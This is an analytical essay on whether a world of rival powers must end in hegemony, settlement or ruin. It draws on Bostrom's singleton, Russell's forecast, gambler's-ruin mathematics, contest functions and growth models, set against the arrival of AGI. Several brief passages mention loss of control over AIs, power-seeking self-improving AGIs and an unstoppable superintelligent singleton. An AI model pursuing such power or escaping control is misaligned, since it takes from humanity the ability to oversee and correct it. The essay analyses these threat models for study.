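# Whether a balance of power can last: decisive victory, lasting settlement and the long-term future

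## The claim that balances of power do not last

A balance of power exists when two or more independent powers survive because none of them can overcome the rest. Examples include Athens and Sparta, the European monarchies of the eighteenth century, and the two superpowers of the Cold War. A world is multipolar if it has more than one independent centre of power, and bipolar if it has exactly two. In polarity theory, a branch of the study of international relations, the number of centres matters most for a system's character and stability. An essay from the Hoover Institution notes that systems with a single superpower are the rarest in history.

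Some writers on the long-term future expect this rarity to end. They think a world of several independent powers must eventually end, because one power wins, the rivals reach a binding settlement over the use of force, or they ruin each other. The idea is about as old as the atomic bomb, but most of its present defenders arrived at it by thinking about artificial intelligence (AI). *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) says that, until recently, most debate about advanced AI assumed that one system would end up in control of everything. It calls the alternative "polytheism", which covers both a "stable-ish equilibrium" among many AIs of similar power and merely a long period of such rivalry. The dispute is about whether that long period can become a lasting equilibrium.

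### Victory, settlement or ruin

The strongest current version of the claim, from 2026, describes two ways competition could end, one of which is victory. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could make economies grow and power shift much faster than before. A modest lead might then widen into a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to disarm or subdue all rivals with acceptable losses. Whoever held it would become a hegemon, a power that no rival or coalition of rivals can overcome.

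A balance of power could also end in a settlement. Suppose that nobody pulls ahead and nobody can tell who would win. Military competition is expensive, so every side could gain by giving up its hard power (the ability to coerce by force or by control of what others need to survive) in return for a guaranteed share of the future. Even rivals with directly opposed aims could gain, since a lottery weighted by each side's chance of victory would give them the same odds as a war without the destruction. The only exceptions are rivals who value each other's losses for their own sake.

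States have not behaved this way, and the usual explanation is the commitment problem, which is that a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise even when both sides would prefer that it did. A state that disarms can rely only on its neighbours' word. The 2026 argument is that AI systems could enforce such promises. Small agreements would then grow into comprehensive ones, because parties who accept the terms would rather put their weapons permanently out of use than leave the result open to challenge. The prospect of one side's victory can also lead to a settlement, since rivals who see a leader pulling away have good reason to bargain or threaten while they still can. The result may be a very lopsided treaty instead of a conquest.

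Critics of this argument say it leaves out a third way for a balance to end, which is ruin. As the stakes rise, one side may come to fear losing so much that it strikes before any deal is ready. Rapid change increases the pressure to settle but also makes promises less credible, and the two-route argument gives no firm reason to expect a settlement to come first. In the 2026 interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, lists a third world war among five major problems that superintelligence would create, because the balance would swing wildly towards whichever nation developed it first. He worries more about concentrated power and about losing control of the AIs.

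Some deals that seem to end a balance of power leave it in place. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China each gain the means to destroy the other's computing capacity, but only by losing their own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that the plan has no procedure for resolving disputes short of that destruction, so bargaining power decides them. Such a deal gives the rivals a new way to threaten each other. It is not a settlement in the sense meant here, an agreement that ends military competition by binding the parties to it.

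### The singleton

Victory and settlement both lead to a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A moral code might also qualify if it required its followers to favour one another and they could enforce it well enough that outsiders found it worth joining. A government of Earth would not qualify if independent colonies beyond Earth were within reach.

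Bostrom also stated the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He called it an open question but thought it "more likely true than not". Part of his argument is that political units have grown over time, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, which now belong to regional alliances and international bodies. He argued that this trend, if it continues, ends in one unit. The trend supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because it is equally consistent with ending at two continental blocs.

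Bostrom also argues that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI could all make central control easier, and that a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could give one agency a decisive lead. A singleton could solve problems such as arms races and a scramble for space, which many independent powers perhaps could not, so support for one might grow, especially after a catastrophe. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. Neither organization took away its leading members' armies. He also acknowledges that cryptography may hamper central control and that people who judge a singleton too costly or too dangerous may resist it.

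Bostrom's verdict gives the two-route argument less support than it first appears to, because he also counts it as a singleton if all advanced cultures come to share fundamentally the same values. His hypothesis could therefore be true even if there were never a victory or a settlement.

### The claim as four premises

The argument needs four premises, and they can fail separately.

1. Exits exist. A world of rivals can pass into victory, settlement or ruin.
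2. The exits are hard to reverse. A world that has taken one of them does not drift back into rivalry.
3. High stakes and strong weapons push rivals towards the exits.
4. Nothing holds a balance for ever. Counter-coalitions, deterrence and distance may delay an exit, but they do not remove the chance of one.

The premise about reversal is the boldest of the four, because every past empire has broken up or lost its supremacy. Its defenders reply that an order run by AI would not age or die, and would have no foreign enemies. Ruin would end the rivalry permanently if it meant extinction, but a collapse that left survivors would probably leave several groups of them, and the rivalry could start again.

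If the exits exist, if there is no way back from them and if nothing blocks them permanently, then the balance ends at some point. Stakes and weapons affect only how soon. If the claim gives no date, no period of continued balance can refute it, however long. It becomes testable only when someone says how likely an exit is in a given period and why that likelihood should not fall over time.

### Could a cold war go on for ever?

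The most common defence of the fourth premise is to describe the alternative and ask whether anyone believes it. If no exit from the balance of power is ever taken, hostile great powers keep armies and aim missiles at each other permanently while their AIs go on improving. Either no gap in capability ever grows large enough for one side to disarm the other, or the leader declines each time to use it. The rivals carry their weapons into space and build computers the size of planets, and still neither overpowers the other. People who argue this way concede that such a future is possible, but find it much less likely than some form of single control, by which they mean a worldwide monopoly on violence that leaves countries otherwise sovereign. Some expect this within a lifetime, though less confidently than they expect it eventually, and want AI development to pause once it arrives.

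Sceptics answer that this shows the alternative is strange, not that it is unstable. Europe has had several independent great powers for most of the time since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Ecologists face a similar puzzle, the "paradox of the plankton", in which many species share a few resources in open water even though simple models of competition predict that a few winners would crowd out the rest. The other side points to the hundreds of small German states that have since merged into a handful. Both observations are correct and compatible, since hundreds of small states can disappear while several large ones remain.

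This claim is often asserted without argument. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *Distributed vs centralized agents* wrote that a single centralised agent is a stable equilibrium in a way that a multipolar world is not, and added that no solar system has five suns orbiting each other. But Castor, in the constellation Gemini, has six stars, which stay together because they are arranged in pairs that orbit one another. The number of stars alone is not enough to tell whether such a system will hold together.

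The case for this claim may also be biased. Ngo's own *Distributed vs centralized agents* suggests that centralised agents are more efficient and distributed ones more robust, and that robustness is hard to formalise because it means performing well in situations that nobody predicted. If so, theorists will tend to recognise the advantages of central control and overlook those of plurality. The critique of *AI 2040* similarly objects to comparing a messy multipolar system with a replacement modelled as "a point mass", as if the new authority had no internal politics.

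A draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, models whether one AGI or several would survive. It assumes AGIs that seek power, plan strategically and improve themselves whenever they can. Those assumptions are reasonable for the danger it studies, but they exclude cautious or contented powers that would pass up a chance to gain an advantage, and such powers might help a balance last.

The list of ways out of a balance of power may also be incomplete. France and Germany are independent states with separate armies, yet war between them is now close to unthinkable. Some who predict single control count a worldwide friendship of this kind as a way of reaching it. That stretches the term, because there would still be several powers and none would have a monopoly on force, even though most of the danger would be gone.

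### Three meanings of "stable"

The two sides also argue about different things because "stable" has at least three meanings. It can mean that no major war breaks out, that no major power disappears, or that at least two powers remain independent. After Kenneth Waltz published his neorealist theory of international politics in 1979, many people came to believe that bipolar systems are more stable than those with three or more powers, and most of them meant less prone to major war. The evidence was largely a single case, the Cold War.

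The end of that same case shows how peace can hold while the other two kinds of stability fail. The Soviet Union had always trailed the United States economically, but as *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* observes, its formidable military forces made it a pole of the system. In 1991 it dissolved without a war between the superpowers, and on the usual count one superpower remained. (The count is disputable. The same article lists China, Russia and the United States as today's great powers, and notes that others see one pole or two.)

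Survival without peace or plurality is rarer, but Carthage is an example. It lost the Second Punic War to Rome in 201 BC but survived as a city and a state for another half-century. The peace terms took most of its fleet and forbade it to make war without Roman consent, which left Rome as the only great power in the western Mediterranean.

A system can still have several great powers after peace breaks down and some of its members are destroyed. Austria-Hungary was universally acknowledged as a great power before 1914. The First World War destroyed it, but Europe still had several great powers afterwards.

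The claim that balances of power do not last is about whether several independent powers continue to exist, not whether they are at peace. A long peace is therefore weak evidence against the claim, and a century of bloody wars is weak evidence for it.

### Russell's forecast

Bertrand Russell made a version of the claim with a deadline in a 1951 essay. He wrote that, unless something quite unforeseen occurred, the century would end in one of three ways: the extinction of human life, a catastrophic fall in population with a return to barbarism, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. These are close to the outcomes on the modern list. None of the three had happened by 2000.

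In 2000 the United States had no serious rival and policed much of the world, so Russell could be defended as nearly right. But he meant a monopoly of weapons, which the United States did not have. Russia still had a vast nuclear arsenal and China a smaller one, and the United States could not have disarmed either without consequences it would have found unacceptable.

Another explanation is that technology slowed down. Russell had lived through decades of accelerating invention and expected more, but the hydrogen bomb was still the most powerful weapon in 2000, and nobody had built a reliable defence against a large attack by intercontinental missiles, so the military position stopped shifting. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because the first full test of a hydrogen bomb came in 1952, after the essay, and the general slowdown in technology is usually dated to the 1970s. Russell's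 alarm also did not depend on new inventions. He expected war once Russia had a considerable store of atomic bombs, but that war did not come even after Russia had built tens of thousands of warheads.

A better explanation is how people handled the weapons they had. In the 1950s politicians on both sides still talked of nuclear war as winnable. Over time leaders accepted that it would destroy both sides, and they threatened it less often. In 1972 the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, helping keep each side vulnerable to retaliation. Russell's three outcomes did not include this kind of bargain between armed rivals without a world government.

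Russell's prediction may have failed by luck. The fact that none of the three outcomes had occurred by the end of the century is strong evidence against his near-certainty, but weak evidence that the danger was ever small. Suppose his wording implied 95 per cent confidence that one of them would occur. He then gave what happened a 5 per cent chance, while someone who put the danger at one in two gave it 50 per cent, so the evidence favours the second view over Russell's by ten to one. An optimist who gave the three outcomes a combined chance of only 5 per cent gave what happened 95 per cent, so the evidence favours the optimist over the second view by less than two to one.

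## How chance and small yearly risks end a balance

The simplest assumption is that the yearly risk stays constant. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that victory, settlement or ruin ends the balance for good, the chance that it lasts a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The chance that it lasts 500 years is under 1 per cent. A smaller constant risk delays the end but does not prevent it. At 0.1 per cent a year, the balance has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

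The yearly chances of the different ways a balance can end add up. If the chance of victory is 0.5 per cent, of settlement 0.3 and of ruin 0.2, a balance has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, and one in five ends in ruin. Removing the risk of ruin alone would raise the average life of a balance from 100 years to 125, but it would still end in victory or settlement.

In mathematics, an absorbing state is one that a system can enter but not leave. The argument from time fails if no way out of the balance leads to such a state, or if the yearly risk falls quickly enough.

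### A risk that falls

If the risk of the balance ending starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every century, the yearly risks over all future time add up to a finite total of 2, and the balance has a between 13 and 14 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk declines smoothly instead of in steps, the chance is about 24 per cent. But the balance can be certain to end even if the risk shrinks towards zero. This happens if the chance of an ending is one in two in the first century, one in three in the second, one in four in the third and so on, because these risks add up without limit.

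| Risk of an ending | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 500 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, constant | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1% a year, constant | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0 |
| 1% a year, halving each century | 37% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 13.4% |
| 1/2 in the first century, then 1/3, 1/4 ... | 50% | 17% | 9% | 0 |

There are reasons to expect the yearly risk to fall somewhat over time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether present events can determine the far future, compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. Once a society has discovered nearly everything there is to discover, new inventions no longer upset the distribution of power. The essay also describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure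 the next twenty, and then the next forty. Rival powers might entrench a balance in the same way.

Doubling the period makes an arrangement permanent only if the chance of failure per period also shrinks. At a constant 5 per cent per period, the arrangement has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but no chance of lasting for ever. The risk may also rise before it falls. Forethought expects rapid, AI-driven growth in capability to put one country or coalition far ahead of the others. If the risk were 10 per cent a year for a decade, a balance would have a 35 per cent chance of reaching the calmer period afterwards.

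Nobody knows the true yearly risk that a balance will end, but how long a balance has lasted is evidence about it. A balance is about ninety times as likely to last 500 years at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. Ignoring interruptions, Europe's balance would have had about a 2 per cent chance of lasting from 1648 until now at a constant risk of 1 per cent a year. That suggests a lower rate for Europe, but the evidence is weaker because people cite Europe as an example because its balance lasted.

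### An end that is not final

If hegemons fall, the system alternates between balance and single rule. Every balance ends, as claimed, but new ones keep forming. If a balance lasts 200 years on average and a hegemon 300, then over a long enough period the system is balanced for 200 years in every 500, or 40 per cent of the time.

This escape fails if even one of the exits is permanent and the chance of reaching it does not fade over time. Suppose that one balance in ten ends in extinction or an order that nobody can overturn, and the other nine end in ordinary hegemony. On average, there will then be ten periods of balance with nine hegemonies between them, and the alternation will stop after about 4,700 years.

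### Three gamblers

The gambler's ruin, a problem in probability, shows how such a risk could arise even if no player has an advantage. Louis Bachelier studied the three-player game in 1912, and Diaconis and Ethier (2020) return to it in *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM*. The players start with a, b and c units. In each round, two players chosen at random toss a fair coin, and the loser gives the winner one unit. A player with nothing left is out, and the last one remaining holds everything.

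Three results follow from what happens to the holdings in an average round:

- **Chance of winning.** Each player's holding is as likely to rise as to fall, so its expected value never changes. At the end it is either everything or nothing. A player's chance of winning must therefore equal its starting share, a/(a + b + c) for the player who began with a.
- **Time to a single winner.** When the players with a and b meet, the product ab becomes either (a + 1)(b − 1) or (a − 1)(b + 1), and the average of these is ab − 1. The sum ab + bc + ca therefore falls by 1 per round on average, whichever pair plays. It reaches zero when one player has everything, so the expected number of rounds is ab + bc + ca.
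- **Time to the first elimination.** The same meeting lowers the product abc by c on average. Since each pair is equally likely, the average fall per round is (a + b + c)/3. The product reaches zero when someone goes broke, so the expected time is 3abc/(a + b + c).

If each player starts with 10 units, it takes an average of 100 rounds for the first player to be eliminated and 300 for only one to remain. The contest between the last two players therefore accounts for two thirds of the expected length. Doubling every player's starting units quadruples both times.

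How many years this takes depends on the stakes. If three powers with ten provinces each fight one war a decade, and each war moves one province, the first of them is eliminated after about 1,000 years and a single power rules after about 3,000. *All In* (2024) covers a version in which players stake everything, and there one of three equal players is eliminated in the first round.

A large lead protects a player less than one might think. If one player starts with half of everything and the other two with a quarter each, the leader still has a 14 per cent chance of going out first, according to *Gambler's ruin estimates on finite inner uniform domains* (2019). The danger shrinks quickly once the lead is extreme. Diaconis and Ethier prove that when the two weaker players hold one unit each, the leader's chance of going out first falls roughly as the cube of the total, so doubling the total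 cuts it to about an eighth.

Real powers break nearly every rule of this game. They choose their opponents, and they can refuse to play. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Three-Gambler Ruin Game* (2024) treats the players as strategists and proves that there is always at least one equilibrium in which each follows a fixed rule. That version stops at the first elimination, so it cannot show how long a two-power world would last. Real powers also grow, and if their holdings grow while the stakes stay the same size, ruin becomes less likely and may never happen. Elimination is not always final either. Poland vanished from the map in 1795 and returned in 1918.

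The assumption of even odds matters most. Two players with ten units each would play for 100 rounds on average at even odds. If the poorer player wins 60 per cent of the rounds, perhaps because others help it, the average rises to about 630 rounds, and at 70 per cent it is about 12,500. If the richer player wins 60 per cent, because its lead helps it gain more, the average falls to about 38. Chance ends the balance in all of these cases, but whether that takes decades or longer than recorded history depends on whether getting ahead helps or hurts a power's odds of gaining more.

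### Societies that take land from each other

The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica have built models in which getting ahead does help, summarised in a chapter of *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (Bisin and Federico, eds., 2021). Several societies share a fixed amount of land, and at most one unit changes hands in each period. A society with more land or more "state power" (the ability to tax, conscript and so on) is less likely to lose a unit. Some societies have institutions that can last. Others, which Levine and Modica call zealots, fight harder than any lasting society but cannot sustain the effort.

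A small number, ε, represents luck. The probability of an unlikely event is roughly ε raised to a power, called the event's "resistance", so events with high resistance become extremely rare as ε shrinks. The weakest society in a divided region has no resistance to losing land, so a run of ordinary victories can unite the region under one ruler. A strong hegemon, by contrast, breaks up only if it loses several units against the odds without recovering them. If each such loss had a chance of one in a hundred, three in a row would have a chance of one in a million.

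Hegemonies still fall in this model, so they are not absorbing states. But when luck plays a small part, they last much longer than the gaps between them, and the region is under single rule most of the time. The hegemon is usually the lasting society with the most state power. Small differences in strength have large effects. If ε is one in a hundred, a hegemon with one more unit of resistance than another will rule for a hundred times as long in total.

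Here, a society that defends its land but never tries to gain any can hold out for a while. Since it never regains the units it loses, its neighbours gradually take all its land. This counts against the hope that cautious powers would make a balance last, but only if such losses sometimes happen.

The model also predicts that many revolts against a hegemon will fail before one quickly succeeds. Levine and Modica compare this with the end of the Qing dynasty in China. Rebellions and foreign attacks failed to topple the dynasty between 1839 and 1910, and then the revolution of 1911 succeeded in under a year. About 35 years of warlords, civil war and Japanese occupation followed, before the Communists took the mainland in roughly three years. This sequence fits the model's prediction, but it is only one case.

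Their longer record fits the simple model less well. Hegemonies prevailed roughly 37 per cent of the time in China, India and Europe over about two thousand years before the industrial revolution, if Europe is given half the weight of each of the other two. They were common in China and rare in Europe. The chapter describes them as non-existent in India, although its table counts the Mughal period as one.

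Levine and Modica attribute the difference to outsiders, powers that can intervene in a region but are themselves hard to invade, such as the Mongols, protected by deserts, and England, protected by the sea. An outsider may support the weaker side or attack a hegemon that is busy elsewhere. If outsiders are strong enough, rule by one power is no longer the usual condition and a balance can last.

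The kind of balance depends on when outside help arrives. In one paper's model of two rivals with outside backers, help that comes too late to matter leaves one side to win. If it comes when a side is nearly beaten but can still be saved, the front settles into border skirmishes, which the paper calls a "hot peace". Somewhat earlier help gives each side enough cover to go back on the attack, and the war moves to and fro for years. If help comes earlier still, both sides are protected near the middle and the front settles again. Outside help can thus preserve both powers while many people die. The paper puts deaths at 8 per 100,000 people a year in the Korean conflict since 1950, which it classifies as a hot peace, and at 380 in the Syrian civil war, which it classifies as a prolonged war.

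To test the role of outsiders, Levine and Modica divide the history of the three regions into 15 epochs, most between two and six centuries long. All four epochs with weak outsiders had a hegemon, while ten of the eleven with strong outsiders had a balance. The exception is China under the Sui and Tang dynasties, from 589 to 906. The fit is impressive, but they classified each epoch's outsiders only as strong or weak, and they already knew how the epoch had turned out. With only 15 cases, it is hard to check whether someone else would have classified them the same way.

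If they are right, a contest for the whole world should usually end in hegemony, because the planet, unlike a region, has no outsiders. A worldwide balance could still last if the contestants themselves were nearly impossible to invade, as each outsider was in its own territory. Oceans once gave some states that protection, and nuclear weapons may now do so.

### The paradox of the plankton

In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked why so many species of phytoplankton, the drifting microscopic organisms that live by photosynthesis, coexist while competing for light and a handful of nutrients. He called this the paradox of the plankton because the species seem to break the principle of competitive exclusion, which holds only in constant conditions.

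Hutchinson's main answer was that conditions change. One species needs time to crowd out the others, and before it can, the season changes and favours another. Military advantage also shifts, as when gunpowder made castles easier to take. But a species of plankton can recover from a few surviving cells, while a state that is weak at the wrong moment may lose both its army and its government. Changing conditions therefore preserve a balance only if the weaker side survives until conditions favour it, and rapid change can just as easily give one side a large enough lead to end the balance.

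Another explanation is that natural enemies hold back the most common species. Viruses spread most easily through it, and grazing animals may also concentrate on it, which leaves room for the rest. Of the explanations, this one applies best to states, because coalitions and outsiders can also hold back a power that gets too strong. It also resembles the gambler's game in which the poorer player has the better odds. But allies, unlike viruses, have to agree to act, and each would rather leave the effort to the others.

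Species also coexist when different things limit them, for instance if one is short of phosphorus and another of light. Athens and Sparta were in a similar position for a time, with Athens supreme at sea and Sparta on land. But a state can adopt its rival's strengths more easily than a species of plankton can. Sparta ended the arrangement by building a fleet with Persian money and destroying the Athenian navy in 405 BC.

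Patchy water also helps plankton species coexist, because currents can carry a species back to a place where it has died out. For states, the nearest equivalents are distance and the return of lost states through revolt or secession. A hegemon that ruled everywhere and could prevent revolts would remove both. Hutchinson's explanation also depends on conditions changing before the winning species can eliminate the others. Unlike plankton, a state can see that it is ahead and deliberately try to eliminate its rivals before conditions change.

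## When a lead in strength or growth becomes decisive

A power that is ahead can eliminate its rivals only if its lead is large enough to win with, and the same lead is worth more in some contests than in others. Economists describe this with a contest function, a formula that turns the resources each side commits into its chance of winning. In the most common version, the chance that side A beats side B is

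A^m / (A^m + B^m)

The result can also stand for A's share of something the sides divide, such as territory. The exponent m, the decisiveness parameter, determines how much an unequal match favours the stronger side. Equal sides get half each whatever the value of m. If A has 60 units and B has 40, A's share is 55 per cent when m is 0.5, 60 per cent when m is 1 and 69 per cent when m is 2.

The differences build up if each side's share in one round becomes its strength in the next:

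| Decisiveness | Leader's share at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| m = 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| m = 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |

Each round raises the ratio between the sides to the power m. At m = 2, a ratio of 3 to 2 becomes 9 to 4 and then 81 to 16, while at m = 0.5 it shrinks towards equality. The length of the gambler's game depended on whether getting ahead helped or hurt a player's odds of gaining more. Here, getting ahead helps if m is above 1, and even a tiny lead then eventually becomes decisive. At m = 2, a side that starts with 51 per cent has more than 99 per cent after seven rounds, only three rounds later than a side that starts with 60 per cent.

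But few wars stake everything. If each round redistributes only a tenth of the total, the leader at m = 2 needs 34 rounds to get from 60 to 96 per cent. The leader still wins, but its rivals have much more time to respond.

### Refuges and surrender

Under the ratio formula, a side that commits nothing loses everything, even if its opponent commits only a single soldier. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, used this odd result to argue for an alternative. The result might be roughly right for a clash on an open battlefield with full information and weapons that never fail. But in most wars there are places to hide, the armies know little about each other, and the victor gets tired or distracted before it has found all the spoils.

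Hirshleifer therefore proposed a formula based on the difference between the two sides. A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(k(B − A))), where k sets how much each extra unit counts. Under this formula, a side that does not resist still keeps something, and an extra unit is most valuable when the two sides are equal. Under the ratio formula with m above 1, an extra unit is most valuable to a side that is somewhat behind. At m = 3, for example, it is most valuable to a side with 79 units facing an opponent with 100.

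The choice of formula affects whether rivals can disarm. Under the ratio formula, if neither side has weapons, either can raise its share from half the prize to all of it with one soldier, so one of them will always arm. Under the difference formula, one soldier adds very little to a side's share. Hirshleifer gives an example in which the prize is worth 100 units of effort to each side and k is 0.04. Neither side gains by arming first, and each keeps half the prize, worth 50 units.

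One side may also give up without a fight. If the prize is worth 400 to A but only 100 to B, A commits about 66 units and B commits none. B keeps about 7 per cent of the prize, which is more than it could gain by resisting. A has the advantage here because it values the prize more, but an advantage in weapons could have the same effect. So a balance can end in victory without a major war if the weaker side expects to keep enough after submitting.

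Theory alone does not settle which formula describes war better. In a survey, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the ways of deriving contest functions into four types and find that all four can produce the ratio formula. This makes the formula a reasonable starting point, but someone would still have to estimate m from actual wars, and m probably changes with the weapons used.

### Two conditions for a lasting anarchy

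In a later paper, *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) used the idea of decisiveness to ask when rivals can go on living without a ruler. He defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each rival divides its resources between production and fighting, and these choices can settle into a stable pattern, so anarchy is not the same as chaos. A version in a later collection (Hirshleifer, 2009) lists struggles for the globe's resources alongside gang warfare in Chicago, claim jumping in the California gold rush and fights between elephant seals.

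Anarchy lasts in this model only if returns to fighting diminish strongly (m is low enough) and each rival's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. If anarchy fails, the result may be a hierarchy or what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", a formless condition that lacks even the order of anarchy.

A simple version with identical rivals shows how the conditions interact. Each rival spends a fraction f of its land's output on fighting and lives on the rest. Fighting strength then determines, through the ratio formula, how much land each rival holds in the next period. Suppose that m is below 1 and that each rival chooses the f that gives it the most income in the long run, taking the others' choices as given. With N rivals, the result is

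f = m(N − 1)/(N − m)

If m is 0.5 and all the land together produces 100 units, the figures are:

| Number of rivals | Fraction spent on fighting | Income left for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33 |
| 3 | 40% | 20 |
| 4 | 43% | 14 |
| 5 | 44% | 11 |
| 10 | 47% | 5 |

Each additional rival makes the others poorer, because they have less land and spend more of its output on fighting. If a rival needs 12 units to survive, four can last but five cannot, so the contest would shrink to four powers, not one.

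More decisive weapons lead rivals to spend more on fighting, which leaves them with less income. With two rivals, raising m from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the fraction spent on fighting from 33 to 82 per cent and leaves each with an income of 9. If the minimum income is 12, even two rivals can't last. A balance can therefore fail because its members spend too much on fighting, even when m is below 1 and weapons aren't decisive enough for a small lead to keep growing.

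More contestants can also make equality unstable. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models groups within a society that accumulate power to win conflicts over resources. The faster a group adds power, the more resources each addition takes, and its chance of winning depends on the difference between its power and its rivals', following Hirshleifer's formula. Closely matched groups push each other to keep building, so none pulls ahead, but a group that falls far behind has less reason to try to catch up. In small societies, the competition between close rivals can preserve equality. Above some number of groups, equality is always unstable, and only a strong dictatorship or a sufficiently concentrated oligarchy can last.

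Papazyan studies competition over things like public funds and favourable policies. His groups need not be able to conquer one another, so the result applies only loosely to states. It also gives limited support to the claim that balances end, because an oligarchy of three still has three independent powers. Both models give reasons for the number of rivals to fall, but neither shows that it must fall to one.

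### Lanchester's square law

Numbers can matter more in battle than a simple comparison suggests. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of combat with modern firearms, in which every soldier can shoot at any enemy. Each side then loses soldiers in proportion to the number shooting at it:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Here a and b measure how effective each side's soldiers are. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why this is called the square law.

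If 60 soldiers fight 40 of equal quality until one side is gone, the larger side wins with about 45 left (the square root of 60² − 40²). If it fights the 40 in two separate groups of 20, one after the other, it wins with about 53 left. An army half the size of its enemy needs soldiers who are four times as effective to fight on equal terms.

Under the law, concentrating forces gives an army an advantage, but that advantage is decisive only if the army is also strong enough to deal with the bystanders. For example, a third power with 50 soldiers could wait until the battle is over, beat the 45 survivors and have about 22 soldiers left, even though it started with fewer soldiers than the winner.

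The law also fails where only a few soldiers can fight at a time, as in a mountain pass. Each side then loses about the same number, and the 60 beat the 40 with only 20 left. Lanchester's equations leave out retreat, reinforcement, surprise, terrain and supplies. They also make the stronger side certain to win, which, as Hirshleifer notes, is what the ratio formula gives when m is infinite. The outcome of real combat is less certain. Hirshleifer cites Trevor Dupuy's study of fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which extra strength generally had its greatest effect when the sides were close to equal, but not exactly equal. Dupuy's explanation was that German units were more effective for their size.

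### Growth that widens a lead

A power can also get ahead by growing faster than its rivals. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, a 10 per cent lead stays at 10 per cent however large they become.

That constant lead might still become more dangerous. Under Hirshleifer's difference formula, with k at 0.04, a side with 60 units has a 69 per cent chance of beating a side with 40. If both grow tenfold, the side with 600 units has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of beating the side with 400. But the formula assumes that one extra unit matters as much between huge armies as between small ones, which is doubtful.

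Growth itself can widen the lead if it accelerates with size. Suppose that dx/dt = x², so that an economy twice as large adds four times as much output in the same time. If x₀ is the starting size, the size at time t is x₀/(1 − x₀t). For starting sizes of 1.1 and 1.0, this gives:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's size relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |
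| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

The leader's size becomes infinite at a time of about 0.91, so no real economy could follow this path to the end. The leader is less than twice as large as the follower until nine tenths of that time has passed, so if growth worked like this, people watching the statistics would have little warning.

In this model, the follower stays the same length of time behind the leader. It reaches any given size, whether 2 or 200, about 0.09 units of time later, or about three years for an economy that starts out growing at 3 per cent a year. The gap in size explodes because the leader grows by more and more during that lag.

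As with fighting, the dividing line is an exponent of 1. If dx/dt is x raised to some power, the larger economy's percentage lead grows when that power is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, a 10 per cent lead shrinks to 1.6 per cent by the time the smaller economy has grown 36-fold.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson applies this kind of growth to AI in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he calls speculative. He assumes AGI that can automate physical as well as cognitive work, so that a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. Growth would then keep accelerating, and a country with an initial lead could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output. This would require output to double at least every couple of years. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks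 are plausible near the limits of technology, but he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

This would be a peaceful route to what Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom thought much depended on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, two projects would probably not make the transition at the same time, so the first could get far ahead. If it took decades, several projects would probably advance together. Under his definition, a leader has a decisive strategic advantage if it could achieve domination, even if the losses involved would be unacceptable.

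The simplest growth model treats each country as self-contained, but countries trade. The United States has about 25 per cent of world output, so if everyone gained access to the new technology at once, the other 75 per cent could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Forethought's essay therefore sets the threshold at more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already exceed that, and the United States might come to exceed it alone. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the essay estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. This makes sense only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times 25 per cent is 200 per cent. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 per cent of world output.

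Another reason Britain is a loose precedent is that it did not outgrow the rest of the world. It became very powerful, but other countries industrialised and overtook it.

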